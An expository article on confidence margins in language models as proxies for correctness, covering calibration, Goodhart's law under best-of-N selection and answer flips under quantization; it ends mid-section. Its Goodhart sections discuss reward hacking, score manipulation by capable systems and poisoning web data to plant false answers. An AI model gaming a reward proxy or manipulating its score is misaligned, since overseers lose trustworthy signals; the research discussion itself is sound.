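# Confidence Margins as Substitutes for Correctness

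## What a confidence margin is and why it stands in for correctness

A confidence margin is the gap between the score a machine-learning model gives its top answer and the score it gives the runner-up. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, compute such scores as they generate text, so anyone with access to the scores can calculate a margin as soon as an answer appears. Checking whether the answer is correct is harder, because someone has to look it up, derive it or run an experiment, and for many questions nobody can do that in time. Researchers and engineers therefore use the margin and similar signals as measurable proxies for their actual target, correctness.

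A typical use of a confidence margin is to decide whether a model's quick answer is good enough. Many current models can answer directly or first write out a chain of reasoning, which takes more computation and does not always help. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate for this choice. The gate has no answer key, so it uses a confidence score computed from the direct answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer stands; otherwise the model runs again with reasoning switched on. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a gate that used the margin could match the accuracy of reasoning on every question while invoking reasoning roughly 30–40% less often. A hypothetical gate with perfect information about which direct answers were wrong did better, with 5% higher accuracy and reasoning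 on fewer than half the questions. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, no confidence signal beat random selection of questions for reasoning across all budgets.

### From scores to a margin

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

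$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so we can read the probability of each letter directly. Suppose they are 0.62 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.03 for D. The probability margin is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. The log-probability margin is ln 0.62 − ln 0.30, about 0.73, which equals the difference between the two logits because softmax divides both terms by the same sum. Neither margin depends on which answer is right, so the probability margin is still 0.32 if the right answer is C.

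For longer answers, Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024) averages the probability gaps at each token of the final answer. One of its problems asks for the price of sixteen glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. Google's PaLM 2 immediately gave the wrong answer, $60, with an average gap of 0.029. When the researchers forced a different first token, one of the resulting responses included the arithmetic and reached the correct answer, $64, with an average gap of 0.994.

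Other implementations average over the whole response, including the reasoning, as in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) and the software toolkit behind CVS Health's *Probability Margin*. The choice matters because, according to *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the tokens of a final answer mostly restate a conclusion the reasoning has already reached, so their probabilities can be very high whether the reasoning was good or bad. Some of that 0.994 may therefore come from the answer repeating an earlier conclusion.

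### The neighbouring signals

The simplest alternative to the gap is the top probability by itself, which is 0.62 in the example. Wang and Zhou tried it and found it slightly worse. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) defends the gap with an example in which the top token has probability 0.6 and the runner-up has 0.55, but this is impossible because the two add up to more than one. A top probability of 0.6 leaves at most 0.4 for the runner-up, so the gap is at least 0.2. The gap adds the most information when the top probability is below one half, because a token at 0.45 could be nearly tied with a runner-up at 0.44 or far ahead of one at 0.05.

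Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, is calculated from the whole distribution, and high entropy means low confidence. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely (1.39 for four options).

Self-certainty also uses every option, but differently. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, defined it as the distance of the model's next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution, averaged over the $n$ tokens of a text, with $V$ the size of the vocabulary:

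$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The inner sum gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including very unlikely ones. Moving a little probability between the two least likely options in the example shows the effect of this equal weighting.

| Signal | 0.62, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.62, 0.30, 0.077, 0.003 |
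|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Probability margin | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability margin | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Self-certainty | 0.66 | 1.13 |

Self-certainty rises by 70% although nothing has changed between A and B, so a result about one of these signals need not hold for another.

Measuring agreement requires no probabilities. One runs the same question several times with random sampling and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven runs split four to three, agreement is 0.57. Researchers also call this self-consistency. It requires several runs, can take only a few values when the runs are few, and works only for answers that can be compared, which rules out most essays and plans.

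Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "very sure". The reply is also generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities in GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. On a set of questions about formal fallacies, the stated confidence was 100 every time. Those models are now old, but Bao and colleagues (2026) make the same general point, that the various signals need not measure a single underlying belief.

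### The signed margin of learning theory

Learning theory, the mathematics of when a trained classifier will do well on new cases, uses "margin" for an older quantity. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) studied classifiers that combine many simpler ones by weighted vote. They defined the margin of an example as the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the largest weight on any single wrong label. This signed margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the classifier is right. For the four options above, the signed margin is 0.32 if the right answer is A, −0.32 if it is B, −0.57 if it is C and −0.59 if it is D. The confidence margin is 0.32 in all four cases. Computing the signed margin requires knowing the right answer, which the user of a confidence margin does not have.

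Much confusion comes from applying results about the signed margin to the confidence margin. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a voting classifier's error rate on new cases is at most the share of training examples whose signed margin falls below a chosen threshold, plus a term that shrinks as the training set and the threshold grow. The theorem helped explain why their boosting method kept improving on new examples after it had stopped making errors on the training examples. On a letter-recognition dataset, the method made no training errors after five decision trees, but its error on new examples fell from 8.4% to 3.1% by the thousandth tree as the signed margins on the training examples continued to grow.

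A wide margin protects both right and wrong answers against flips, which are changes of the final answer after a small disturbance. Schapire and colleagues' sketch of the proof relies on the fact that a large margin, positive or negative, makes the label hard to change by small adjustments to the voting weights. Once a classifier makes no training errors, every signed margin on the training set is positive, so the signed margin equals the width of the gap there. On a new question nobody knows the sign, so a wide gap doesn't prove that the answer is right.

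### Why a wide gap should go with a right answer

There is nevertheless a good argument for the confidence margin, and it runs through log-odds. On a question with exactly two possible answers, the log-probability gap $g$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the top answer, and the sigmoid function converts it back into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives about 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. If these percentages are accurate, about 88% of the answers with a gap of 2 will be correct, and we can know this without an answer key. The margin would then be as good a guide to correctness as anything else we could compute from the two probabilities.

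A confidence margin is a good substitute for correctness only if the model's odds are accurate, and training gives some reason to hope they are. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the usual training loss is minimized in expectation only when the model's probabilities match the true distribution of the labels. In a language model's first phase of training, though, the "labels" are the next words of text that people wrote, and people repeat mistakes. The paper also found that image classifiers of the time were overconfident. Once a network classified nearly all its training examples correctly, training could lower the loss further by raising the network's confidence.

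Repetition can also inflate the gap, because log-odds add up properly only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose one source supports an answer with log-odds of 2, and the training data contain three copies of it. A model that adds the copies as if they were independent arrives at a gap of 6, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8%, even though the source is still right only 88% of the time.

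The conversion also assumes two options. With four, a gap of 2 can correspond to a top probability anywhere from 71%, if the other three options are equally likely, to 88%, if only one of them has any probability. In the worked example, the gap of 0.73 would convert to 67%, but option A has 62%. The whole argument also assumes that nobody has picked the answer, or shaped the model, for the sake of the margin. Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it, applies when this last assumption fails.

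### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence and the observed share of correct answers. In Guo and colleagues' illustration, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences with larger bins counting for more:

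$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts ties as half a win. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.6, the six possible pairs give four wins, one tie and one loss, so AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Ranking the answers at random would give 0.5 on average.

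A signal can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If six of ten answers are right, a signal that is always 0.6 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which four are wrong. If the signal is instead 0.99 for the right answers and 0.95 for the wrong ones, the AUROC is a perfect 1. But with ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.374.

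Researchers disagree about which measure deserves priority. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because agreement and stated confidence may rank answers well even when their values don't match actual accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment because raising all confidences by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The right choice seems to depend on the use. A ranking is enough for withholding the least confident tenth of answers, but promising 95% accuracy above a threshold requires confidence values that match actual accuracy.

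A confidence signal can have a respectable AUROC across many questions without any ability to choose between two answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and scored a signal that depended only on each question's difficulty, not on the answers. Its AUROC was 0.83 and its ECE 0.01. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROC values for real confidence signals on factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The simulation does not prove that real signals measure only difficulty, and a different spread of difficulties would give a different figure.

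### Reading, selecting and training

How much that matters depends on how people use the signal. The mildest use is just to read it, as in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' gate, which uses the score to determine whether to keep the direct answer but doesn't let it affect the content of that answer. A signal of difficulty can be quite helpful there.

Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Kang and colleagues score whole answers by self-certainty, and *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies the same score to candidate steps of reasoning. Selection is a more demanding use of a confidence score because the candidates share a question, so its difficulty cannot separate them. Picking the maximum also favours any answer whose score is high by chance, a risk that Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

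*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* builds its training signal from the gap between the top two tokens, with no answer key. The gaps might widen because the model gets better at the questions, or just because its logits get larger. Doubling every logit in the four-option example raises the log-probability margin from 0.73 to 1.45 and the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.80, but A remains the top answer.

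## The mathematics of choosing by an imperfect score

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". This is too general to predict what happens when someone samples a hundred answers and keeps the one with the widest margin. The result depends on how the score goes wrong, and in simple cases we can calculate it.

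### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a score can stop tracking its target when it is optimised. One of these, regressional Goodhart, affects every imperfect score, because selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. If we sample twenty answers and keep the one with the widest margin, its margin is probably wide partly because the answer is good and partly by luck, such as a phrasing that happened to make the last few tokens easy to predict.

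Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the score and the target are no longer related as they were before. Suppose margins work well on ordinary responses, but one response in a thousand gets stuck repeating the same sentence. Each repetition is easy to predict, so that response's average margin could be wider than any ordinary response's, whether or not its answer is correct. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post that introduced the four mechanisms, gives a geometric example. Score, on the horizontal axis, and target, on the vertical, form a tilted cloud of points, and only points inside a large circle around its centre can exist. If we sample more and more points and always keep the one with the highest score, the target improves at first, but eventually the point we keep is at the far right of the circle, where the target is only average.

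Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that raises the score without improving the target. For example, if we asked a model to write its answer twice and measured the margin on the second copy, the margin would probably go up without the answer being any more correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model (a model trained to score responses) may learn to favour length, and optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. *Goodhart Taxonomy* adds that causal Goodhart disappears when we only pick among existing samples, so it is mainly a danger in training.

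In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals deliberately manipulates the score. A company that wants language models to repeat a false claim about its product could publish the claim on hundreds of web pages, and models trained on those pages might then give the false answer with a wide margin. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial effects as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, but plausible in later systems.

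Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, expect the mechanisms to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A score that works well for choosing among ten answers could therefore fail when choosing among ten thousand.

### A score with independent noise

We can solve the regressional case exactly if the score is the target plus normally distributed noise, which is also Manheim and Garrabrant's model. For now, let the target $T$ be the quality of an answer on a continuous scale. Let the error $\xi$ be independent of it, and give both a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

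$$S = T + \xi$$

The score $S$ then has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. Since $T$ and $\xi$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each of them accounts on average for half of any score we observe:

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. Multiplying this by 1.41 gives 2.18, the average score of the highest-scoring of ten answers. Halving that score gives 1.09, the answer's average target.

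| | Random answer | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 2.18 | 3.55 |
| Average target | 0 | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| Average target if we could choose by the target itself | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The winning score is on average twice the target, and the overstatement grows from 1.09 with ten samples to 1.77 with a hundred. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. Selection still delivers 71% of the improvement we would get by choosing on the target itself, and a hundred samples give a better result than ten. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore advises choosing the highest score when regressional Goodhart is the only problem. "Collapse" seems too strong a word for this case, since the target averages half the score however high the score is.

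We can estimate the chosen answer's quality by scoring it again with a second signal whose error is independent of the first signal's. For the best of ten, this second score would average 1.09, because its errors didn't affect the choice. But independent errors are hard to find. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

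### When the highest scores belong to wrong answers

Selection does harm if wrong answers are common among the very highest scores. Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Half of its answers are correct and score 2, 49% are wrong and score 1, and 1% are wrong and score 3. We draw $N$ answers independently and keep the one with the highest score.

The chosen answer is correct if no answer scores 3 and at least one scores 2. The probability that no answer scores 3 is $0.99^N$. This includes the cases in which every answer scores 1, which have probability $0.49^N$, so we subtract them:

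$$P_N = 0.99^N - 0.49^N$$

| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is correct | Average score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 74% | 1.78 |
| 6 | 93% | 2.04 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.09 |
| 69 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.63 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 2.99 |

The first few extra samples help because they make it likely that at least one answer scores 2. After about six samples that is nearly certain, and further samples mainly increase the chance of drawing a 3. The average score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

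The usual statistics would not reveal this problem. Across all the model's answers to this question, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.92 however many answers we sample, because sampling doesn't change the pool. The AUROC is 0.98, far above what real confidence signals usually reach. The correlation changes only among the winners, where it turns negative once $N$ reaches 5.

Iyengar proves a general formula for any score with distinct levels. Let $R_b$ be the share of answers that score at or below level $b$, and $q_b$ the accuracy of the answers at that level:

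$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) q_b$$

The bracket is the probability that the winner comes from level $b$. As $N$ grows, the winner almost always comes from the top level, so $P_N$ approaches the accuracy there, which is zero in the example. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, more samples never lower $P_N$, because they only move the winner to levels that are at least as accurate. Under the same condition, raising the score threshold for answering doesn't lower the accuracy of the answers given. Correlation is a poor check of this condition because the top level may contain too few answers to affect the correlation much.

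The same rise and fall occurs with actual language models. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, collected 60,000 responses from a small model, Pythia-1.4B, to a single prompt. They set the proxy score equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring few per cent, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The true reward of the best-of-$N$ response first rose with $N$ and then fell, which followed from how they had constructed the proxy. They also trained small reward models on preference labels with 25% added noise, and some of those runs showed the same pattern even though no one had deliberately reversed the scores. The "true" reward in that experiment was the output of another reward model.

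Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold, which is six samples in the three-level example. Their theorem that best-of-$N$ selection has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward looks too strong. Suppose one in a hundred of the answers that score 3 scored 4 instead and was correct. The chance of a correct choice would become $0.99^N - 0.49^N + 1 - 0.9999^N$, which reaches 93% at $N=6$, is below 6% at $N=500$ and exceeds 99% at $N=100{,}000$. A decline therefore need not be permanent, although few people would draw enough samples to see it reverse.

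### The tail of the error

With continuous scores, the result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* for scores that equal the target plus an error. They keep only the options that score above a threshold and examine what happens to the target as the threshold rises. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimising the score is useless for the target and strong if it is harmful. All of their theorems assume continuous distributions, and nearly all assume that the error is independent of the target.

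A yes-or-no target shows why the tail matters. Let the target be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let half of all answers be correct. To get above a threshold $m$, a wrong answer needs an error above $m$, while a correct answer needs an error only above $m-1$. Among the answers that pass, the odds of being correct are therefore

$$\frac{P(\xi > m-1)}{P(\xi > m)}$$

The table gives the resulting accuracy for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the probability of an error above $x$ is $x^{-2.5}$ for $x \ge 1$.

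| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 57% |

With normal errors, an error above 10 is so much rarer than one above 9 that nearly every answer that passes is correct. Exponential errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional unit, so raising the threshold eventually stops changing the share of passing answers that are correct. Under the power law, errors above 10 are almost as common as errors above 9, so a very high score is mostly error and is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

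El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtained the same three patterns, mostly for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5 without selection. With exponential error, the average target levels off as selection tightens, which is a weak Goodhart's law. Their formula puts the plateau at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and at 0.58 if it averages 1. With power-law error, the average target rises, falls and finally returns to 0.5. Over part of that range, the score and the target are negatively correlated among the selected options, which makes the law strong. If target and error are both normal, the correlation among the selected options shrinks towards zero extremely slowly, and the average target keeps rising.

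They also derive a rough rule for how selective one can be when large errors are common. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and target, keeping less than about half of the options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The three-level example doesn't fit the rule well. Its correlation of 0.92 would put the limit at 41%, yet choosing the best of six does very well.

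Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is less dangerous than heavy-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common in the real world. Confidence margins are calculated differently, so these measurements don't establish whether their error is light-tailed too.

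### Errors that depend on the target

If the score's errors are independent of correctness, a correct answer is at least as likely as a wrong one to pass any threshold, whatever the tail, so selection cannot make accuracy worse than that of a random answer. Power-law errors can at most cancel the benefit of selection. Accuracy in the three-level example drops far below 50% because the errors depend on correctness. The error, which is the score minus the target, is always 1 for correct answers but sometimes 3 for wrong ones.

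El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case also drops the assumption that the error is independent of the target. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is heavier where the target is worse. Very high scores then come mostly from very bad options, and the average target value among the selected options falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence in two particular models. They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

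| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Score and target stay positively correlated among the selected options, and the target reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the target still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average target stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average target falls to its minimum |

These names don't quite match the earlier ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an evenly spread target with power-law error a strong case, but it is a weak one here because the average returns to 0.5, not 0.

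In Majka and El-Mhamdi's first model, target and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high threshold $m$, the average target among the selected options is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, the factor is one half, as before. Dependence changes the factor, but as long as the target varies more than the error, the average target still grows without limit and the outcome is benign. A negative covariance can even help, because errors then tend to lower the scores of good options, so those options must be better to pass.

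In the second model, the target has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law whose largest values occur mostly when the target is small. As the threshold rises, the average target among the selected options falls toward zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what happens under independence. If the probability of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, the average target among options scoring above 100 is about 0.0001, and if it falls as $1/x^3$, the average is about 0.000001. Majka and El-Mhamdi built this dependence into their model, so the result doesn't show that lighter tails are generally worse, but it does show that we can't judge whether selection is safe from the tail alone.

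Correctness satisfies only some of these assumptions. It is bounded, so the worst outcome is an accuracy of zero, not an infinite loss. It takes only two values, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems don't cover it as stated, although the odds calculation above extends the argument to this case. The serious difficulty is the assumption that the error is independent of correctness. A probability margin lies between 0 and 1, so if we treat it as correctness plus error, the error is zero or negative for every correct answer and zero or positive for every wrong one. The error could be independent of correctness only if the margin were always exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

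Rescaling the margin avoids the contradiction, but then the margins of wrong answers would have to follow the same distribution as those of correct answers, lowered by a fixed amount. Nothing in the way models compute margins makes that likely. Probability margins also have no infinite tail, though log-probability margins can be arbitrarily large. Iyengar's formula is more useful for both kinds because it requires neither this fixed shift nor a particular tail, only that the candidates be independent draws.

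### Correcting the score for its error

There is a standard Bayesian reply to all this, which is to replace the raw score with the expected target given that score. Statisticians call it shrinkage because it usually pulls extreme scores back towards the average. In the normal model with mean 0, it multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the variance of the target and the variance of the error:

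$$\hat{T} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\,S$$

When the target and the error both have variance 1, shrinkage halves every score. This removes the overstatement but doesn't change the ranking, so the choice stays the same. Shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. If the target has variance 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of one third shrinks only to 1.5, making it the better pick.

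Demski and Garrabrant describe a more extreme case. The target has a standard normal distribution, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A raw score of 10.3 almost certainly means a target of 0.3, since the alternative is 20.3, which practically never occurs. A raw score of −8.5 almost certainly means a target of 1.5. Choosing by raw score would therefore pick the first candidate, even though its target is probably lower. With ten candidates, choosing the highest raw score gives an average target of about 1.12. Choosing the highest Bayes estimate gives 1.54, as good as choosing by the target itself, because the estimate removes almost all the noise.

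The same correction fixes the three-level example. We replace each score with the accuracy at that level, so a score of 2 becomes 1, and scores of 1 and 3 become 0. The chosen answer is then correct whenever any of the $N$ sampled answers is correct. The probability of this is $1-0.5^N$, which is 98% for six answers and rises with $N$.

But we could make this correction only because we knew that answers with a score of 3 are wrong. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they can be trusted only if the assumed distribution reflects the world well enough. This matters most for extreme scores, which selection favors and for which data are scarce. If we checked 64 answers to the example question by hand, we would have a 53% chance of finding none with a score of 3. In that case, we would see that answers with a score of 1 are always wrong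 and those with a score of 2 always right, and would probably guess that a score of 3 is better still. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers would have a score of 3, and so be wrong, in 63% of cases.

Using data from other questions provides more high scores but can mislead in a different way. Iyengar examined scores for attempted fixes to software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test set for programming systems. The AUROC was 0.79 when he pooled all the tasks and 0.75 within a task. The pooled figure was higher partly because easier tasks had higher scores overall. His method estimates the error distribution from a small labelled sample. It works well for choosing how to spend computation, but it predicted the accuracy of the top-scoring answer at larger $N$ no better than a simple fitted curve did.

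If the errors among the top-scoring options are unknown, we can select less aggressively. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, or picking at random from the top fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the three-level example, a random pick from the top 10% is correct 90% of the time and one from the top 2% is correct half the time, but one from the top 1% is always wrong. To choose a sensible fraction, we need to know roughly how common the misleading answers are, but not which ones they are.

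*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each answer's score before choosing. It trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and treats poor predictions as a sign of uncertainty. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-$N$ selection first improved and then got worse as $N$ grew, while the corrected version kept improving. The method depends on misleading answers looking unusual, as a response stuck in a loop would, so a common misconception written in fluent prose would look typical and keep its high score.

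## Perturbation experiments on which answers flip

In a perturbation experiment, researchers ask a model the same question at least twice, changing something between attempts that should not affect the answer, and record whether the answer flips. They might store the model's numbers less precisely, process the question alongside different requests, reorder the options, add typing errors or express mild disagreement. Because the right answer stays the same, any flip comes from the model. With an answer key, researchers can check whether right answers flip less often than wrong ones.

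### Flips behind a steady accuracy

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model is quantized, meaning that its numbers are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Engineers usually judged a quantized model by its accuracy, which in most tests stayed within two percentage points of the original model's. Yet with some methods, up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

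These switches nearly cancel, which is surprising because on a four-option question any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of making it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the probability margin. For Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the margin averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 wrong ones. By chance, about 18 of those 53 would become right, so accuracy would drop by only 1.2 points. The actual loss tends to be smaller, because changed wrong answers become right somewhat more often than chance predicts.

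Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. Other researchers count any change of answer, so flip rates from different papers are not directly comparable. The omitted changes are useful for studying what a margin measures, because they show instability in answers that are wrong both before and after the perturbation.

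### A noise model of flips

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, propose a formula for the chance of a flip. They studied reward models that pick the higher-scoring of two responses. Let $m$ be the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one, so $m$ is a signed margin and $|m|$ is the confidence margin. Suppose quantization adds to $m$ an error $\varepsilon$ that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, regardless of $m$.

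A right decision has a positive $m$ and flips if $\varepsilon$ is below $-m$. The probability of this is $\Phi(-m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wrong decision has a negative $m$ and flips if $\varepsilon$ is above $|m|$. Because the normal curve is symmetric, one formula covers both cases:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

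| Margin divided by noise, $\lvert m\rvert/s$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

The formula does not depend on the sign of $m$, so right and wrong decisions with equally wide margins are equally stable. If the formula were exact and we already knew the margin, a decision that stayed unchanged under the disturbance would give us no further evidence that it was right. Wide margins could still be more common among right answers, as they were for Llama 2, but that depends on the language model and the questions and does not follow from the noise model.

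Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantization method. They estimated $s$ from how far the margins moved, without using the number of flips. In each combination, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had $|m|/s$ below 2. This roughly matches the formula, which would put 98% of flips there if margins of every width were equally common.

The normal curve predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20–45%. But ranking decisions by margin identified flips well, with an AUROC of 0.93 on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs. Any formula in which flips become rarer as the margin grows would give the same ranking, so this result supports using the margin to detect fragile decisions but provides little evidence about the shape of the noise.

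Right and wrong decisions were also not fully symmetric. Among decisions with $|m|/s$ below 2, wrong ones flipped 1.5 to 3 times as often as right ones. Wrong decisions may have had narrower margins even within that range, but this probably explains only part of the difference, because the formula accounts for each decision's margin and still predicted 1.1 to 2.4 times as many flips from right to wrong as occurred. Its predictions for flips from wrong to right were within 20% of the observed number in 19 of the 30 combinations. Right decisions therefore seem somewhat more stable than wrong ones with the same margin, at least in these reward models, and nobody has explained why.

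The formula failed more seriously on some generative judges, which are language models that read both responses and reply "A" or "B". It predicted too few flips in two of six cases. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the observed rate was 37.6%. Some of the judges' decisions flipped at $|m|/s$ between 3 and 5, where normally distributed noise would almost never cause a flip.

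Symmetry would also fail if a disturbance pushed every margin in the same direction. Suppose the error averages $b$ instead of 0, with a negative $b$ favouring wrong answers. Then the two probabilities separate:

$$P(\text{flip}\mid\text{right}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|+b}{s}\right), \qquad P(\text{flip}\mid\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|-b}{s}\right)$$

With $|m| = s$ and $b = -s/2$, a right answer flips 31% of the time and a wrong one only 7%, so not flipping would be evidence that an answer is wrong. Shewale and colleagues found that the direction of harm varied across models. One 4-bit format made one family of reward models easier to fool with persuasive but wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and another family harder to fool.

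### Flips in ordinary operation

Answers also flip without a deliberate change such as quantization. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Systems that run language models process many requests together, and the other requests in a batch can affect this order. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured the effect on a small Qwen3 model across 3,380 problems, always taking the most probable token so that random sampling could not cause differences.

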